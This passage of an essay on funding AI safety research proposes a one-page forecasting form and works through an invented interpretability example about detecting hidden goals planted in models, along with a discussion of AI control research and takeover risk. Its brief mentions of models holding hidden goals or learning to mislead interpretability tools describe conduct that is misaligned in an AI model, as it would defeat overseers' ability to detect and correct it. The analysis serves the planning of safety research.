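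The constant is named after Arthur Compton, who supported the first nuclear test after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, put his estimate below 3 in 100,000. A press report on Tegmark's proposal, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, cites a 1959 interview in which Compton gave odds of slightly less than one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of about 90, which is a good reason for companies to publish their calculations along with the result.

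Errors in the method can matter more than the calculated risk. If a company calculates a one-in-a-million risk, but there is a 1% chance that its method is badly wrong and the true risk is 10%, the overall risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nobody has a settled method yet, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research topic.

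To show how much a particular safeguard helps, a company would have to calculate the constant with and without it.

### A one-page form

An agenda's authors could combine these ideas on a single page.

| Line | What to write |
|---|---|
| Definition of X | A test that outsiders can run, with a pass mark and a date |
| Chance of achieving X | The probability with no funding and at two budgets |
| Chance of success | P(S \| X) and P(S \| not X), with a definition of S |
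| Chance of harm | How likely a failed attempt is to make things worse, and by how much |
| Costs | Money, experienced researchers, computing power and time |
| Shared assumptions | Anything the agenda relies on that other agendas also rely on |
| Milestones | Earlier tests, the chance of passing each, and the new estimate of P(X) after a pass or a miss |

An agenda should define X as a result that people can check, such as "finding nine in ten hidden goals in models that the team has never seen". "Understanding how models think" is too vague, because nobody could tell when it had happened. The definition should also require the new method to beat its best rival, since tools that ignored models' internals did best in the largest published audit. The agenda must then use the same definition of X on every line.

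The estimate with no funding accounts for the chance that another team achieves X anyway. Comparing the estimates at the two budgets shows how much difference more money would make, as in studies of energy research.

P(S | X) covers everything that happens after the test. AI companies might not use the method, or it might arrive after the systems it was meant for. If X is due at the end of 2028 and dangerous AI could arrive in 2027, P(S | X) should be lower to allow for that.

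The line for harm matters most for safeguards that partly work. Research on AI control, for example, tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* thought that this research mostly increases the risk because it makes early warnings less likely. Researchers who propose a control agenda may disagree and put the chance of harm at zero, but they would then have to defend that number.

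Listing shared assumptions helps a funder avoid supporting several agendas that would all fail for the same reason. Many interpretability projects, for instance, assume that goals researchers plant in a model resemble goals a model develops by itself.

A milestone is useful only if the authors say beforehand how it would change their estimate. The estimates after a pass and after a miss, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to today's P(X). Some milestones should check whether anyone will use the research. If a leading AI company agreed in advance to hold back any model that failed the test, that would be a reason to raise P(S | X), which is otherwise hard to update before X is achieved.

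### An example for interpretability

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes an agenda with 30 to 60 full-time staff. The agenda's theory of change is that researchers can quickly build tools with "immediate, measurable impact" on problems such as detecting hidden goals. The entry does not give a measure or a date for that impact.

Here is how one programme within that agenda might fill in the form at the end of 2026. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

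| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of X | By 31 December 2028, the tools find at least 90 of 100 hidden goals that an outside auditor has planted by several methods. They raise at most 5 false alarms on 100 ordinary models, and find at least 20 more goals than the best method that ignores models' internals. |
| Chance of achieving X | 5% with no funding, 20% with $20 million, 30% with $60 million |
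| Chance of success (no AI takeover by 2050) | 60% with X, 50% without it |
| Chance of harm | If the attempt fails, a 20% chance that companies trust the tools anyway, which would lower the chance of success by 3 percentage points |
| Costs | At the smaller budget, 15 experienced researchers for two years, with computing power included in the $20 million |
| Shared assumptions | Planted goals resemble natural ones, and models do not learn to mislead the tools |
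| Milestone | By 31 December 2027, the tools find at least 60 of 100 hidden goals. The chance of this is 40%. With the $20 million budget, P(X) would rise to 44% after a pass and fall to 4% after a miss. |

With $20 million, the chance of achieving X rises by 15 percentage points, and X is worth 10 points of success:

benefit = 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points

harm = 0.80 × 0.20 × 3 = 0.48 points

gain = 1.5 − 0.48 = 1.02 points

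The first $20 million adds 1.02 points, or about 0.05 points per million dollars. Another $40 million adds 1.06 points, about half as much per dollar, for a total gain of 2.08 points.

A funder who distrusts the 60% figure can calculate the break-even value. If X raises the chance of success by only 3.2 points, the programme's benefit equals its harm of 0.48 points. Since the chance of success is 50% without X, the programme is worth funding only if the chance with X is above 53.2%, and it must be further above if the money has other good uses.

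### After a missed milestone

Suppose the programme has spent $8 million by the end of 2027 and misses its milestone. The chance of achieving X with the remaining $12 million is now 4%. The chance that another team achieves X also falls, say from 5% to 1%, because the miss suggests that the problem is hard. The value of continuing is then

benefit = 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 points

harm = 0.96 × 0.20 × 3 = 0.58 points

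gain = 0.3 − 0.58 = −0.28 points

The programme should stop, assuming companies will not trust tools whose makers have publicly given up on them. Even a funder who thinks the harm is imaginary would get only 0.3 points for $12 million, half the rate promised for the whole programme at the start.

If the tools pass instead, P(X) rises to 44%, the chance that another team achieves X rises to 11%, and the gain is 2.96 points. A funder who decides at the start to stop after a miss can expect an average gain of 0.40 × 2.96 = 1.19 points. The average cost is $12.8 million, because the funder spends the remaining $12 million only 40% of the time. The gain per dollar is nearly twice what it would be if the funder always paid the full $20 million.

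With a single pass mark, finding 59 hidden goals counts as a miss, just as finding 10 does. Estimating P(X) separately for each of several score ranges would avoid this problem.

### Who should make the estimates

The programme's leaders should define X, describe the costs and choose the milestones, because they know the work best. They should also give their own odds, but nobody should rely on these alone, because the leaders may be as overoptimistic as those of clinical trials were. Two or three people with no stake in the grant should each estimate P(X) before seeing anyone else's figures. AI forecasters could add cheap estimates for the nearer milestones.

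Suppose one outside estimator puts the chance of achieving X at 4% without funding and 12% with $20 million, and another puts it at 15% and 25%. If they accept the other entries, the programme adds 0.27 points by the first estimator's figures and 0.55 by the second's. The second is more optimistic about X than the programme's leaders but values the programme less than they do, because someone else may well achieve X without it. If the funder could gain 0.5 points by spending the $20 million elsewhere, only the second estimate favours funding the programme. The funder should find out why the estimators disagree before averaging their numbers.

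Disagreement about the value of X would matter even more. If estimates of that value ranged from 4 to 20 points, the gain would range from 0.12 to 2.52 points. Researchers also have a reason to choose a high figure for their own agenda, so a single panel should estimate P(S | X) and P(S | not X) for all the agendas a funder is comparing.

A panel would also make the forms consistent with each other. The interpretability form implies a 50.5% overall chance of success without funding (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 50%). If campaigners for a treaty say that success is impossible without one and that governments have a 10% chance of signing, their form implies an overall chance of at most 10%. A funder can't compare the gains on these two forms, because they assume very different overall chances of success. The panel could choose one overall chance and ask all the authors to use it, then repeat the comparison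 with a much lower chance to see whether the ranking changes.

An outside auditor should score each milestone when it falls due. Someone who gave the 2027 milestone a 40% chance would get a Brier score of 0.16 after a miss, while someone who gave it 80% would get 0.64. If the team changes its definition of X, the auditor should still use the original one, because otherwise teams could avoid recording a failure. Apart from the milestones, the auditor can score only the estimate of P(X) at the budget the programme received.

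### Inflated odds and the cost of honesty

Researchers who want money have a reason to exaggerate their chances, but the milestones make this harder. Suppose the programme's leaders raise their estimate of P(X) from 20% to 60% and still say that it would be 4% after a miss. Even if a pass made X certain, they would have to give the milestone at least a 58% chance:

0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.04 ≈ 0.60

They would then have to defend this forecast a year later. They could avoid this by saying that a miss would hardly change their minds, but a funder would see from the form that the milestone was worthless.

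A funder can also detect exaggeration across many grants. If thirty teams each give a milestone a 40% chance, about twelve should pass. If only six do, the teams were probably too optimistic. Were their forecasts right and the milestones independent, six or fewer would pass only about 2% of the time. The funder could then lower the next round of estimates, including those from teams with no record.

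The opposite worry is that an honest team will lose its funding to one that promises more. This is likely if only some applicants fill in the form, so a funder should require it from everyone. The funder should also rank applications by gain and cost instead of by P(X). A project with a 90% chance of achieving something that raises the chance of success by half a percentage point adds at most 0.45 points. The interpretability programme adds more than twice as much, although it will probably fail.

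AI companies have a stronger reason than researchers to give favourable numbers. A company that published a 10% chance of losing control would invite regulation and lawsuits, and Tegmark wants the figures to create political pressure. Companies should therefore show outside assessors the evidence and let them publish their own estimates. Sensitive details can stay private, as MIRI's challenge allowed, but the milestones and their results should be public so that others can calculate base rates from them.

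A funder unsure whether the form would work could first ask grantees to fill it in after the grants are awarded, when exaggeration can no longer win them money. The first milestones would fall due about a year later, and the funder could compare the results with the forecasts before using the form to choose between applicants.
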